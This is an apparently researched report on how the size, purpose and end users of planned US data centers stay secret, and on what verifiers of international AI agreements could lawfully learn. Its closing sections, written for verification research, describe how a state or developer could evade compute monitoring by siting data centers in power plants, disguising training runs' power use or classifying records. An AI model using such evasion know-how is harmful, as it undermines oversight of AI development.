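A data center's yearly electricity use is probably environmental information, because the definition includes energy, but it is less likely to count as information on *emissions*. In a 2016 case that Greenpeace's Dutch branch brought over the weedkiller glyphosate, the Court of Justice held that a link to emissions, even a direct one, is not enough by itself. Most emissions from a data center's electricity come from power plants elsewhere, and the kilowatt-hours used do not show how much those plants emitted. An authority could therefore still weigh the company's commercial interests against disclosure.

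The case for disclosing backup-generator data is stronger because diesel generators release exhaust at the site. In *Bayer CropScience* (2016), another pesticide case, the court counted the nature, quantity, date and place of foreseeable releases under normal conditions as information on emissions. A permit file with measured exhaust or expected emissions would very likely qualify. The EU database has only the energy the generators supplied, which is an indirect measure of exhaust, so a court could rule either way on that figure.

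The permit file would also be more useful for estimating a data center's size. The yearly energy from backup generators may reflect little more than tests and power cuts, but a permit for 40 generators of 3 MW each would show 120 MW of backup capacity. If four were spares, the rest could supply about 108 MW during a power cut. That figure could still underestimate the total load, since an operator may not back up every computer.

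A pending complaint could clarify whether the confidentiality clause is legal, whereas a ruling on pesticides cannot settle how the rules apply to data centers. A group of investigative journalists filed the complaint with the treaty's compliance committee in September 2026, as Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) explains. It argues that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centers secret, according to Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026). The committee can find that the EU has broken the treaty, but it cannot strike down the regulation.

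### Mason County under European rules

In February 2025, PJM posted a slide giving the size, county and schedule of the request for the Mason County campus in Kentucky. If the same campus were in the EU and opened in December 2026, as the customer requested, its operator would have to file its first confidential report by May 15, 2027, almost 27 months after PJM posted the slide. If it opened a month later, in January 2027, the first report would not be due until May 2028.

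European officials would then receive details that PJM's slides leave out, including the site's owner, operator and actual annual energy use. In Louisiana, commission staff will get comparable reports on Meta's electricity use only because a settlement requires them.

The two systems also miss different data centers. PJM's slides can omit a site that existing power lines can serve. The EU requires a report from every site above 500 kilowatts, except those covered by its proposed defense exemption. But an operator can violate that rule and stay out of the EU database by not reporting, as most had done by April 2026. A developer in PJM's territory whose campus needs a new transmission line has much less control over whether the request appears.

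## How long the secrecy lasts and what ends it

The table compares how long each fact stayed hidden in 11 American projects for which enough dates are available. It counts months from the earliest known NDA, land offer or filing. "Size" means megawatts, not floor area. "Not by 32" means the fact was still hidden in month 32, the last month with evidence.

| Project | Starting point | Size | Purpose | End user named | End user confirmed |
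|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason County, Kentucky | Land offer, November 2024 | 3 | 9 | 23 | 23 |
| Beaver Dam, Wisconsin | NDA, December 2023 | 27 | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| Menomonie, Wisconsin | NDA, February 2024 | Unknown | 17 | Not by 32 | Not by 32 |
| Kenosha, Wisconsin | NDA, May 2024 | Unknown | 6 | 6 to 20 | 6 to 20 |
| Rosemount, Minnesota | NDA, July 2022 | Unknown | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Hermantown, Minnesota | NDA, May 2024 | Not by 22 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
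| Farmington, Minnesota | Planning, date unknown | Unknown | 6 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Project Cumulus, Missouri | NDA, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 3 weeks after withdrawal | Never |
| Project Blue, Arizona | NDA, some time in 2023 | 19 to 30 | 18 to 29 | 19 to 30 | Not by December 2025 |
| Piqua, Ohio | Tax vote, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 or more | 9 or more |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Power-plant filing, October 2024 | 1 or more | 0 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |

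Some entries in the table depend on judgment. Beaver Dam's confirmation came at 23 months, or 24 by the later date that Wisconsin Watch gives. Reporters have linked Menomonie's shell company to Meta, but that link doesn't count here as naming the end user. For Piqua and Hyperion, the earliest known date is a public vote or filing, so the real waits were longer.

### Three Minnesota cities

Hermantown, a city of about 10,000 next to Duluth, signed an NDA with the construction firm Mortenson on May 31, 2024. *Hermantown officials deceived citizens, manipulated public process* (Ramos, 2025) uses the city's emails to reconstruct what followed. In January 2025, a landowner asked the mayor and a city official whether the project was a data center. The official drafted a reply saying the city had no information to share and suggesting that the landowner ask Mortenson. The mayor proposed leaving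 out that suggestion. The same month, staff removed the code name "Project Loon" from slides for a council meeting.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Northeastern Minnesota mystery project identified as data center* (2025) revealed on September 23, 2025 that the Hermantown project was a data center. The newspaper had used a records request to obtain a January letter in which a city consultant mentioned "a large data center complex". Google did not identify itself until March 3, 2026, according to MPR News' *Tech giant Google is behind controversial data center proposal in Hermantown* (2026).

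In the surrounding county, 22 employees and three commissioners signed NDAs with Mortenson. The county's economic development director suggested that such agreements were common for larger projects. But when Ramos requested every NDA that county employees had signed in five years, only one of those he received was unrelated to the data center.

The length of the secrecy in Rosemount depends on when the count starts. The city signed its NDA in July 2022, and the University of Minnesota, which was selling the land, disclosed Meta's name 14 months later, in September 2023. However, Kaszuba, in *How Meta wanted*, found that a Meta representative was already exchanging drafts of the agreement in June 2021, 27 months before the disclosure. The table counts from the signing date because drafts from the other cities aren't available, so its figures for them are probably too low as well.

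Meta asked Rosemount for a five-year NDA, and the city got it down to two years. Meta's name became public before the two years were up. An NDA's expiration is not known to have ended the secrecy in any of the 11 projects.

Farmington's figure is the least certain. It comes from the head of an environmental group that has sued several other Minnesota cities over such projects. She told Kainz that the city was six months into planning before residents knew the project was a data center. City officials said nothing publicly until the developer, Tract, presented its application, according to the Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* Tract is building the campus, but that doesn't establish who will use it.

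### Project Cumulus, named after it was withdrawn

In St. Charles, Missouri, a developer proposed a $1 billion data center on 440 acres under the name "Project Cumulus". Two city officials signed NDAs with Spark Innovations. The mayor, also bound by an NDA, told Kainz that he had pleaded with the developers for months to let him share details. A lawyer for the end user identified it only as a Fortune 100 company that operated very large data centers.

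The developer withdrew its application the day before a council meeting on August 19, 2025, according to Baxtel's *Project Cumulus*. The council then banned new data center applications for a year.

KCUR's *Google linked to secretive Missouri data center that spurred protests* (2025) appeared three weeks after the withdrawal. It reported that at least seven LLCs, registered in four states, were involved in Google data centers and each had at least one of the same two officers. The St. Charles NDAs listed one of those officers, Michael Montfort, as the manager of Spark Innovations. Spark Innovations was also behind a data center in West Memphis, Arkansas, that Google had just confirmed was its own.

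The reused LLC is stronger evidence than the shared officers, and it shows that a company's announcement in one state can expose its plans in another. The project had already been withdrawn, and Google did not respond to the reporters.

### Median waits, with and without the unfinished cases

The median is the middle value when the waits are put in order. A median calculated only from projects whose secrecy has ended leaves out those that are still secret. Statisticians call the omitted cases censored because only the minimum length of their waits is known.

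The next table shows three ways to calculate the median, in months, using the midpoint where the first table gives a range.

| Fact | Dated events only | Adding projects where the fact was still hidden | The same, without Piqua and Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 | 22 to 25 | 23 to 26 |
| Purpose | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| End user named | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| End user confirmed | 14 | 21 | 23 |

In the first column, the end user's name appears to take longer to reach a news report than to be confirmed, which is impossible because a confirmation also names the company. The discrepancy arises because Project Blue counts toward the naming median but not the confirmation median, as nobody had confirmed an end user there by December 2025. Including Project Blue and Menomonie as unfinished cases raises the confirmation median from 14 months to 21.

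The exact length of an unfinished wait doesn't affect the median as long as it is longer than the middle value. An average would require guessing when Menomonie's end user will come forward.

The last column is the best estimate because it leaves out the two projects whose secrecy began at an unknown time before the first public record. It suggests that the public typically learns a project's purpose after a little over a year and the company's name after nearly two. The size figures are much less reliable because they come from only four projects.

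Withdrawn projects make it harder to estimate how long the secrecy lasts, because a company that gives up on a site may never confirm its involvement. Treating Project Cumulus as an ordinary unfinished case would assume an announcement that probably isn't coming. An announcement ends the secrecy around some projects, but it lasts indefinitely around others because they are withdrawn first.

### Why exposed secrets look short

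Adding the unfinished cases corrects only for projects somebody has already noticed. Suppose ten projects begin in January 2025, and five become public after 12 months and five after 36. A researcher who looks in December 2026 will find only the first five and conclude that secrecy lasts a year, although the true average is two years.

Some proposals are rejected without ever reaching a public meeting. In February 2026 a Texas water agency, the Red River Authority, signed an NDA with a possible data center developer. In May it rejected the developer's application for lack of water. The public knows about the proposal only because a lawyer whose parents live in the area looked into it and the Texas Tribune reported what she found. There is no way to tell how many similar proposals remain undiscovered.

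News coverage can also distort the sample in the opposite direction, because reporters are more likely to investigate a project that stayed secret for two years than one whose owner was known early, like Microsoft's in Becker, Minnesota. Meta is behind five of the 11 projects and probably a sixth, so the medians may reflect Meta's habits more than the industry's.

Projects' purposes may be staying secret for longer. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Texas Tribune that developers now have an incentive to hide that a project is a data center for as long as they can, because opposition begins once people know.

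### What ended each secret

This table classifies the first disclosure of each fact, where its cause is known.

| Cause | Size | Purpose | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility filing | Mason County, Beaver Dam | Hyperion | None |
| Corporate record | None | None | Piqua, Project Cumulus |
| Leak or released document | None | Hermantown | Beaver Dam, Project Blue |
| Air permit for backup generators | None | None | None |
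| Lawsuit | None | None | None |
| Announcement, application or statement by the company or officials | Project Blue, Hyperion | Mason County, Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Rosemount, Farmington, Project Blue | Mason County, Rosemount, Hermantown, Hyperion, probably Kenosha |

The end user's name is known in nine of the projects. In five of them, the company or the officials working with it probably disclosed the name voluntarily. In the other four, outsiders revealed it first, seven months before the official announcement in Beaver Dam and about four months before it in Piqua.

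Even a planned announcement may depend on a legal deadline. In Rosemount, the university told Meta's representative, who used the alias "Ken Confidential", that the buyer's name would appear in the public papers for a meeting of the university's governing board. The papers were due out on September 1, 2023, six days before the meeting. Meta couldn't keep its name out of them if it wanted the board to approve the sale.

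No air permit for backup generators exposed any of the 11 projects. Developers probably apply for these permits late, when other records have already revealed the main facts. The closest example comes from Bells, Texas, where resident Mason McCallister found a permit for a power plant. The applicant had the same address as Black Mountain, a company that was contracting with landowners around him. At a town hall in March 2026, Black Mountain's chief executive confirmed to him that the company was exploring a data center near his home. The permit helped him identify the developer, but not an end user.

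### A 13-month lawsuit in The Dalles

Lawsuits are missing from the table partly because they are slow. In 2021, The Oregonian asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centers there used. The city refused, calling the figures a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered their release, the city sued the newspaper to block it. The city settled in December 2022, about 13 months after suing, and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

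It was already public knowledge that Google owned the data centers, so the lawsuit settled only one remaining question. If residents learned that a new project was a data center in month 14, the median for disclosure of a project's purpose, and immediately began a 13-month lawsuit over the company's name, they would win in month 27, when the company would probably have already announced itself.

Records requests are much faster when nobody goes to court. In Tucson, reporters had Amazon's name within two weeks. In Hermantown, it took from spring to September, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Louis County leaders blasted for signing data center-related NDAs*.

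### Does size become public before the name?

In these cases, a project's size didn't always become public before its end user's name. In Mason County, the megawatts were public 20 months before Meta's name. In Beaver Dam, the size came out 11 months after the name. In Project Blue and Hyperion, the two came out within weeks of each other, although the capacity of Entergy's proposed plants had already given a rough idea of Hyperion's size.

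Hermantown is another exception. Minnesota Power's *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026) identifies the customer as Harmony Group LLC, a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but blacks out the amount of power in the contract. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Data Centers* lists customers' load estimates among the details that may stay nonpublic.

The petition still gives some clues about the campus's size. It relies on a Minnesota law that defines a data center as a facility designed for a load of at least 100 MW, so the campus is probably at least that large. The agreement would also add 300 MW of wind power and 400 MW of battery storage. Their 700 MW total doesn't measure the campus's load, because batteries only store electricity and wind farms rarely run at full capacity.

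Mason County seems to differ from Beaver Dam and Hermantown because of its grid operator. PJM's slides often give the megawatts an unnamed customer has requested, but the other two places are outside PJM's territory. The public probably does learn the size of many large projects in PJM's region before the customer's name, but this sample includes too few of them to show it.

The answer also depends on what counts as size. In May 2025, a business journal reported that an unidentified developer was proposing 1.8 million square feet of industrial buildings in Hermantown. The floor area was public four months before anyone outside the project could confirm that it was a data center, and ten months before Google's name was public.

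### Does the name come out before the vote?

Large projects need several approvals, so the answer depends on which vote is decisive.

| Project | Approved before the end user was named | Decided at or after naming |
|---|---|---|
| Mason County | Final rezoning, May 2026 | Tax deal, October 2026 |
| Beaver Dam | Predevelopment agreement and tax district, 2024 | Power contract, May 2026 |
| Rosemount | City's master development plan | University's land sale |
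| Hermantown | Rezoning, October 2025 | Development agreement and permit, October 2026 |
| Project Blue | County land sale, June 2025 | City annexation, refused August 2025 |
| Piqua | Tax abatement, November 2025 | None known |
| Hyperion | None known | Power plants, August 2025 |

In six of the seven projects, officials took at least one major vote before the public knew the end user. Fort Worth, Texas, did the same when it approved incentives for a Meta data center, according to the Texas Tribune. But in most of these projects another important decision came after the end user was named, so naming usually comes after the first major approval and before the last.

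The order matters because early votes make later ones easier. At Rosemount's first planning hearing, which lasted six minutes, the only speaker was a consultant for the unnamed applicant. A commissioner expressed concern about how much flexibility the developer would get, but the commission approved the plan unanimously.

In Hermantown, the public had almost eight months between Google's announcement and the final votes. In the last weeks, Google dropped a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks and cut the project from four buildings to three, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). The council approved the project unanimously on October 30, 2026.

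It is hard to say how much Google's name had to do with these concessions. Opponents had organized the previous autumn, soon after learning that the project was a data center, and one of them told MPR News that Google's involvement didn't change anything. In St. Charles, residents stopped a project without knowing whose it was. People living nearby may care more about a project's purpose than its end user.

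### What independent trackers add

Texas does not publicly track data center development, so the Texas Tribune counted projects partly by combining databases from companies that follow the industry, and found at least 248 planned in the state. Residents can use a list like this to learn that an unfamiliar LLC has a project elsewhere, but trackers often depend on public announcements. Data Center Map, for example, added Google to its Hermantown entry in March 2026, the month Google announced its plans.

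Trackers can also be wrong about ownership and progress. Baxtel's *Google* describes Harmony Group as a subsidiary of a Delaware corporate services group, but Minnesota Power calls it a subsidiary of Alphabet. Baxtel may have mistaken the LLC's registered agent for its owner. Data Center Map listed the campus as "permitted" in October 2025, a year before the council approved its special use permit.

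Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, launched its Frontier Data Centers database in November 2025. The database combines satellite images with permits and company statements. Analysts can identify cooling equipment on or beside a building and estimate how much heat it can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so analysts can use this figure to estimate the site's power capacity. Repeated images also show how quickly construction is progressing.

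This method can help where a utility has redacted the megawatts, but only after the developer has built enough to see. Satellite images would not have shown the size of the Hermantown project during the 21 months when Google's name was secret, because construction had not begun. Coverage is also limited, as Epoch estimated at launch that the sites in its database held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity.

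Satellite images can't show who owns or rents the computers. Epoch relies on documents, news reports and company statements for that, and it indicates how confident it is in each attribution, so readers can tell a confirmed owner from a likely one. If no public document points to the tenant, Epoch may be able to estimate only the campus's power use.

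## What an outside verifier could lawfully obtain

Most of the people who tried to identify the company behind a data center in the earlier cases were residents, reporters or parties to a utility case. An outside verifier, checking whether a country has declared its large computing sites, might be none of these, and American law gives foreigners, residents, parties to a case and government agencies very different rights to information.

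The table ranks five kinds of verifier by how well they could learn the five facts about an unannounced American campus that will draw power from the grid. A rank of 1 is best, and verifiers with about equal access share a rank. No treaty inspectorate for computing sites exists, so the inspectorate's ranks assume a treaty that requires countries to declare planned sites and lets inspectors visit them.

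| Verifier | Size | Place | Start date | Purpose | End user | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency with compulsory powers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | It can order utilities and companies to answer, and can keep asking until it reaches the tenant |
| Treaty inspectorate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | It receives declarations and can look inside the building, but depends on the host country for plans and names |
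| Intervenor under a protective order | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | It can read the power contract if there is a commission case, though the contract may name only a shell company |
| State resident or news organization | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | It can request local records, but exemptions often cover the company's name |
| Foreign researcher | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | It can read slides, deeds and company registrations, but often has no right to request anything else |

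These ranks are judgments, and a particular case could reverse some of them. For example, a reporter with a leaked memo knows more than an intervenor whose case has not begun. The verifiers with the best access are the least free to share what they learn. A foreign researcher can publish everything she finds, but an intervenor has promised not to publish the contract, and a statistical agency may have to keep each site's data confidential.

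### Federal records: open to foreigners, but rarely the right records

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives "any person" a court-enforceable right to agency records (Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, 2025). A researcher outside the United States can therefore file a request with FERC on the same terms as one inside it.

Intelligence agencies may not release records under FOIA to foreign government entities or their representatives. The Department of Justice reads this ban as including international governmental organizations, so a treaty inspectorate could not use FOIA to request records from the CIA. A researcher at an independent university could, although one working for a foreign ministry might count as its representative.

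The bar does not affect requests to FERC, which is not an intelligence agency. It would matter more to someone looking for a secret government data center, because an intelligence agency might run it. Even then it would change little, since the agency would also refuse to give classified records to Americans.

A bigger problem for a foreign verifier is that FOIA covers only federal agencies. A large-load request goes to a utility and sometimes on to a grid operator such as PJM, and neither is normally a federal agency. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that supplies part of Kentucky, is an exception. Anyone can send it a FOIA request about a customer, though it may have grounds to refuse.

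The most likely ground for withholding records is Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but not the payment figures. A trial court ordered it to release those too because, under a test from 1974, disclosure was unlikely to cause "substantial competitive harm".

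The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

Before this ruling, a requester could have argued that publishing a campus's megawatts would not seriously hurt Meta. Now the company mostly has to show that it keeps the number secret, and its NDAs are good evidence of that. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, agencies may still withhold only what they reasonably expect to cause harm, so requesters can make a weaker version of the old argument.

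FOIA's Exemption 4 stops protecting a fact once it is public. After PJM posted the Mason County customer's 2,200 MW figure, FERC could not plausibly have called it confidential, but by then a verifier could get it from PJM without a FOIA request.

### State records: often for residents only

States and counties hold more of the useful records, and the Constitution lets them refuse requests from citizens of other states. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), a Rhode Islander wanted to know why Virginia had been slow to pursue his child support, and a Californian wanted property tax records for a client. Virginia refused both because its records law serves only its own citizens. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that access to public information is not a "fundamental" right of citizenship and that Virginians pay the fixed costs of keeping the records.

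The Court listed similar laws in seven other states, including Delaware, where many data-center shell companies are formed. Virginia's law is a serious obstacle because so many data centers are seeking power there. A foreign institute could not have insisted on answers to the requests about NDAs that Bonds and Newby sent to Virginia's localities.

Virginia opens court clerks' records, including property deeds, to "any person", and most counties put their tax assessments online. The Court suggested that a state might violate the Constitution if it hid title documents from citizens of other states. That protection does not extend to foreigners, but Virginia's rule covers them too. So a foreign researcher can usually find the LLC that bought a site, even where she cannot request the county's correspondence with that company.

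Kentucky used to accept records requests from anyone. The Kentucky General Assembly's *HB312* (2021) replaced "person" with "resident of the Commonwealth", but it defined residents broadly to include people who live or work in the state, owners of real property there, companies from elsewhere that have registered with the Secretary of State, and anyone authorized to act for one of these. A foreign institute could therefore make requests by registering, buying a small plot of land or finding a Kentucky partner.

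An outside verifier would need to qualify as a Kentucky resident before requesting records. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-303* (2025), a man gave an address in Lexington, Kentucky, but asked the City of Fort Thomas to mail the records overseas. After the city refused, he said he was living abroad, and the attorney general upheld the refusal. In the attorney general's *26-ORD-176*, the requester lost because he had not stated in writing how he qualified as a resident.

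Some news organizations count as residents wherever they are based. Broadcasters need an American license, but a newspaper qualifies if it comes out at least 50 weeks a year and meets requirements about its news content. A foreign daily would apparently qualify, but many smaller online outlets would not. The Fort Thomas requester also relied on a Substack newsletter with 55 subscribers, but the attorney general doubted that it was a newspaper or magazine. The Kentucky Attorney General's *26-ORD-247* (2026) found that an outlet that apparently published only online videos did not qualify either.

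Kentucky legislators tried to tighten the rule with *House Bill 567* (2026). The original bill would have required companies from outside Kentucky to have a physical location in the state, removed the option of acting for a resident, and let officials demand photo identification. The House and Senate passed different versions. The House sent the bill back to a committee on April 15, and it had not become law by late April.

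The residency requirement is only an inconvenience for anyone with a partner in Kentucky. The exemption for businesses that have not announced their interest in the state is much harder to get around, as Setty-Botkin and NBC News found in Mason County.

### Finding the end user of a gigawatt in Kentucky

Suppose a European research institute reads in PJM's slides that an unnamed customer wants 1 gigawatt in a Kentucky county, and it wants to know who will use the computers. The table lists the institute's lawful options, with delays based on legal deadlines and on how long the Mason County requests took.

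| Route | Likely reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Read PJM's slides | Size, county and schedule, but no name | None |
| Search deeds and company registrations | Perhaps an LLC, and a parent company if a filing contains a clue | Days, once a sale has closed |
| Ask the utility or the developer | No comment | Days |
| Request county records in the institute's own name | Refusal because it is not a resident | 5 business days |
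| Request county records through a Kentucky partner | Refusal because the company has not announced itself | 5 business days, or 4 to 7 weeks including an appeal to the attorney general |
| Send FERC a FOIA request | No record of the name, or refusal under Exemption 4 | 20 working days, or 40 with an appeal |
| Ask FERC for the grid model, which is CEII | Refusal, or a model without the customer's name | 4 to 12 weeks |
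| Follow or join a state commission case | A redacted contract, and probably no right to intervene | Months, and only after the utility files a contract |

An institute that sent all its requests on the same day could have every refusal after about 12 weeks, if the agencies met their deadlines. In Mason County, it would then have waited about 17 more months for the vote on Meta's tax deal. A lawsuit might have been faster or slower, but to succeed it would have needed a Kentucky court to read the exemption differently from the attorney general.

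Agencies do not always meet their deadlines. On June 5, 2025, Whitney Marion asked the Kentucky Public Service Commission for its records on a proposed data center in Oldham County. She still had no proper answer on June 16, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-172* (2025) found that the commission had broken the law. But such a finding does not punish the agency or entitle the requester to exempt records.

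The institute might instead ask the state for a list of every large project, hoping to find the gigawatt it is looking for. Zachary Tackett tried this in 2026, when he asked Kentucky's Cabinet for Economic Development for records identifying the counties it was considering for data centers and other projects above 50 MW, along with the projects' code names. The cabinet searched the email of the four employees, out of 76, most likely to have such records and found 14,730 pages. It said that reviewing and redacting them would take 737 hours. The Kentucky Attorney General agreed in *26-ORD-307* (2026) that this was an unreasonable burden.

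The cabinet's estimate works out to three minutes a page. In an earlier case that the attorney general cited for comparison, the agency had allowed 20 seconds a record. At that speed, the cabinet would have needed about 82 hours. Pages full of trade secrets may take longer to read, but the attorney general compared only the total hours and did not address whether three minutes a page was reasonable.

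The institute's partner might avoid this problem by asking for a single existing document, such as the cabinet's latest list of active projects with the company names removed. The cabinet could still rely on other exemptions, but it could hardly argue that one list would take 737 hours to review. If the cabinet released the list, the institute could search council agendas for a code name from it, as AZ Luminaria did with "Project Blue".

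Kentucky's open-meetings law may also help a verifier. Officials can discuss a prospective business in closed session, but the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-OMD-103* found that a county's Fiscal Court had no right to close its discussion when the location of a data center project was already public. In such a case, a partner could attend the meeting. The officials might still refer only to "the company", but they would have to discuss the tax incentives in public, and the details could narrow down which company it was.

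Outside researchers can learn more about data centers that are already running. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled detailed information on 403 large American sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. One co-author works for the industry directory Baxtel, but the team still had to estimate the sites' electricity use. A foreign institute could build a similar list, but it would provide little information about a campus still waiting for its power.

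### What a national agency may ask, and whom it may tell

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, is probably the American body closest to having a national list of data centers' power use. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. The agency identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). A company with ten data centers there could therefore take part by reporting on only its smallest.

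In an April letter (EIA, 2026), EIA administrator Tristan Abbey told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the pilots would lead to a mandatory national survey. According to the letter, the pilot questions covered annual electricity use, type of data center, floor area, year of construction and on-site power generation. Data on on-site generation is especially useful because a utility may have no record of the power a campus generates for itself.

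EIA proposed the national survey on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data center whose computing equipment is designed for at least 1 MW, far below the 50 MW that FERC suggested for large loads. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents a year, starting in 2027. The notice does not state whether respondents would have to answer, although Abbey had earlier planned to make the survey mandatory.

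It matters whether the EIA survey is mandatory. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reported that fewer than a third of companies replied when a Texas agency asked how much water their data centers used. Even a legal duty may not be enough, as the EU found with its compulsory database, so EIA would probably need to penalize companies that fail to answer.

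Even with perfect responses, the survey would be a poor way to find new requests because it would cover energy used in the previous year. A campus could not appear in it until after the computers had started running. EIA has not published a list of questions, and the pilot topics in Abbey's letter do not include the tenant's name. The agency ranks high in the table because Congress could empower it to ask for more than it now plans to.

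EIA also could not give an outside verifier its data on a single site. It plans to publish only totals, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. That law lets agencies promise to use respondents' answers only for statistics. An employee who willfully reveals a respondent's identifiable data can go to prison for up to five years. Even another federal agency could not use the answers to investigate a particular company without its consent.

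This promise makes sense for a statistical survey, because companies answer more honestly when the answers cannot hurt them. But it makes the survey nearly useless for verification, since a total for 1,400 data centers would not reveal that one was missing. A treaty could require companies to consent to sharing their answers with inspectors, or Congress could give the job to an agency that does not make the same promise.

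President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came closer to what a verifier needs. It told the Commerce Department to require anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports would have gone to the government, not the public, but the order shows that an agency could ask for a site's location and computing capacity directly instead of inferring them from its electricity use.

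One newer measure might fill part of the gap. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of electric utilities. EIA publishes most of that survey utility by utility. If it did the same for computing sites, the figures for a small cooperative with one large campus would reveal the campus's size, much as a jump in a small PJM zone would.

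The same report says that FERC has approved a rule requiring utilities in PJM's territory to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. The register would be the closest thing yet to a list of the sites a verifier cares about. However, the report does not mention public access, and FOIA will not cover the register if PJM keeps it.

### How AI verification proposals would use power data

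Researchers who design ways to check international AI agreements mostly assume that a verifier would get power data by agreement or by spying, and they give public records a small role.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a country can use without the other side's permission. They say a government could collect grid data "via espionage" or measure grid activity with devices. It would then estimate how much computing a site's electricity could support. They warn that such rough measurements may catch only large violations.

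A simple calculation shows how large. Suppose each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A 50 MW site would then run 25,000 chips:

25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 7.8 × 10²⁵ in 90 days

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations. A site just under FERC's suggested threshold could do nearly eight times as much computing in three months, so verifiers could not rely on large-load requests to catch violations of an agreement that limited training to 2024 levels. The requests would be more useful under an agreement that limited only the largest sites, such as those of a gigawatt or more.

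In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and then check that they stay where their owners declared them. They argue that searching for buildings is less reliable, partly because a developer could spread one training run over many smaller sites. Their approach needs "some participation from monitored countries", including physical access to data centers.

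They also doubt that power data could show what a known site is doing. A country with enough resources could disguise a forbidden training run by making its power use look like permitted work. Detecting this is a different problem from finding the site, and none of the five facts in a large-load request would solve it. A request is unlikely to give a purpose more specific than "data center."

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking known data centers from finding hidden ones. At data centers that inspectors already know about, power meters and other sensors would help check that the owner had declared all the computing done there. The host would have to let inspectors install them. To find hidden data centers, the paper relies more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. It treats satellite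 images and open-source information as useful but less robust supplements.

An agreement could make grid requests much more useful by requiring utilities to show inspectors their large-load files. Inspectors would see requests years before construction, including ones that never appear on a public slide. They could compare the files with the country's declarations and ask about any missing sites. This would cost much less than installing meters in every data center, but it would depend on utilities handing over complete files.

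### Would the same clues expose a secret government program?

Companies in the American cases hid their plans from rivals and residents but always told some part of the government. Grid slides, utility case filings and meeting papers revealed those plans because no government was determined to keep the documents secret.

A government hiding its own data center could remove most of these clues. It could classify the records, which would exempt them from FOIA, and refuse to confirm that they exist. It could order the utility and grid operator to leave the project out of public planning documents. It would not need county zoning approval on federal land, and it would have no reason to create an LLC or seek a tax break. An outside verifier might therefore find nothing, even with every right in the table's bottom two rows.

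The typical delays in the commercial cases are no basis for predicting how long a state program would stay secret. Meta kept its name quiet until it needed a public vote or was ready to announce, but a secret program might never need to do either. Officials who leaked classified information about it would also risk prison, rather than the lawsuit they risk for leaking a company's name.

A gigawatt campus on the grid needs transmission lines, substations and cooling equipment, which are harder to hide than paperwork. In a country as large as the United States, a verifier could not find the campus by comparing national generation with the consumption of declared customers. A site drawing 1 gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.2% of national consumption, which is too little to stand out from ordinary errors in the data. It would be conspicuous in a small region, such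 as the territory of East Kentucky Power Cooperative, but the government that publishes the regional figures could also alter them.

A data center that generated its own power on site would not need the grid. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center in a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. There would still be other evidence. A gas plant producing 1 gigawatt burns around 175 million cubic feet of gas a day, which normally requires a pipeline, and satellite images could show the plant and its cooling equipment. A verifier would then know that something large was using power there, but a government could claim it was a factory, and only an inspection or an informant could establish whether that was true.

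Corporate secrecy could also help a government hide a data center. If an intelligence agency hired a private developer to build a campus, the developer would file through an LLC, use a code name and ask officials to sign NDAs, as it would for Meta or Google. The campus would look like any other project with an unconfirmed end user, such as the one in Menomonie. It would be much easier to notice if every other large campus in the country had a named end user.
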